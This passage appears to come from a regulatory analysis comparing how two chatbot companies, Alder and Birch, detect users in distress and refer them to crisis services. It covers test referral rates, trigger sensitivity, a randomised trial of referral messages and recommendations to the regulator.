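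| Referrals in 300 unannounced tests with indirect signs of distress | 240 | 90 |
| Changes to the trigger | One, with an overlap month | Threshold raised in March, no overlap month |
| Users who contacted a crisis service | 6% with a new message, 4% with the old one | Not measured |

Alder's trigger correctly flagged about 6,000 conversations and missed 2,000, so its sensitivity is about 75%. This is close to the 80% referral rate in the tests. Half of its referrals were in conversations that were not risky, which is a real drawback for those users.

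Alder compared the two messages in a randomised trial with 1,900 users in each group, and the crisis line counted how many contacted it. The share was two percentage points higher with the new message (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). If Alder refers 7,000 different people a year, the new message should lead about 140 more of them to contact the service, though the figure could range from about 40 to 240. A trial this size had an 80% chance of detecting such an effect if it was real, and a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement if the message made no difference. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, compared with almost exactly 1 for the referral count.

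The trial does not show that Alder saved any lives. At the death rates assumed earlier for flagged users, Alder would need about 50 years to enrol enough people to find out.

Birch has ten times as many conversations as Alder but the same number of referrals. If its users were at risk as often as Alder's, it would have had 80,000 risky conversations, and its trigger could have caught at most 15% of them. If Birch's users mostly want help with homework, that could explain the low count, but not why the chatbot failed to offer a referral in 210 of the 300 tests. The threshold also rose in March, and nobody can tell how many referrals that prevented.

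The regulator should accept Alder's claim that its new message gets more people to a crisis line, and ask it to reduce false flags. It should make Birch run the old threshold alongside the new one and pay for a sample of unflagged conversations. Until that sample exists, the companies' published figures will show 2,000 missed cases at Alder and none at Birch.
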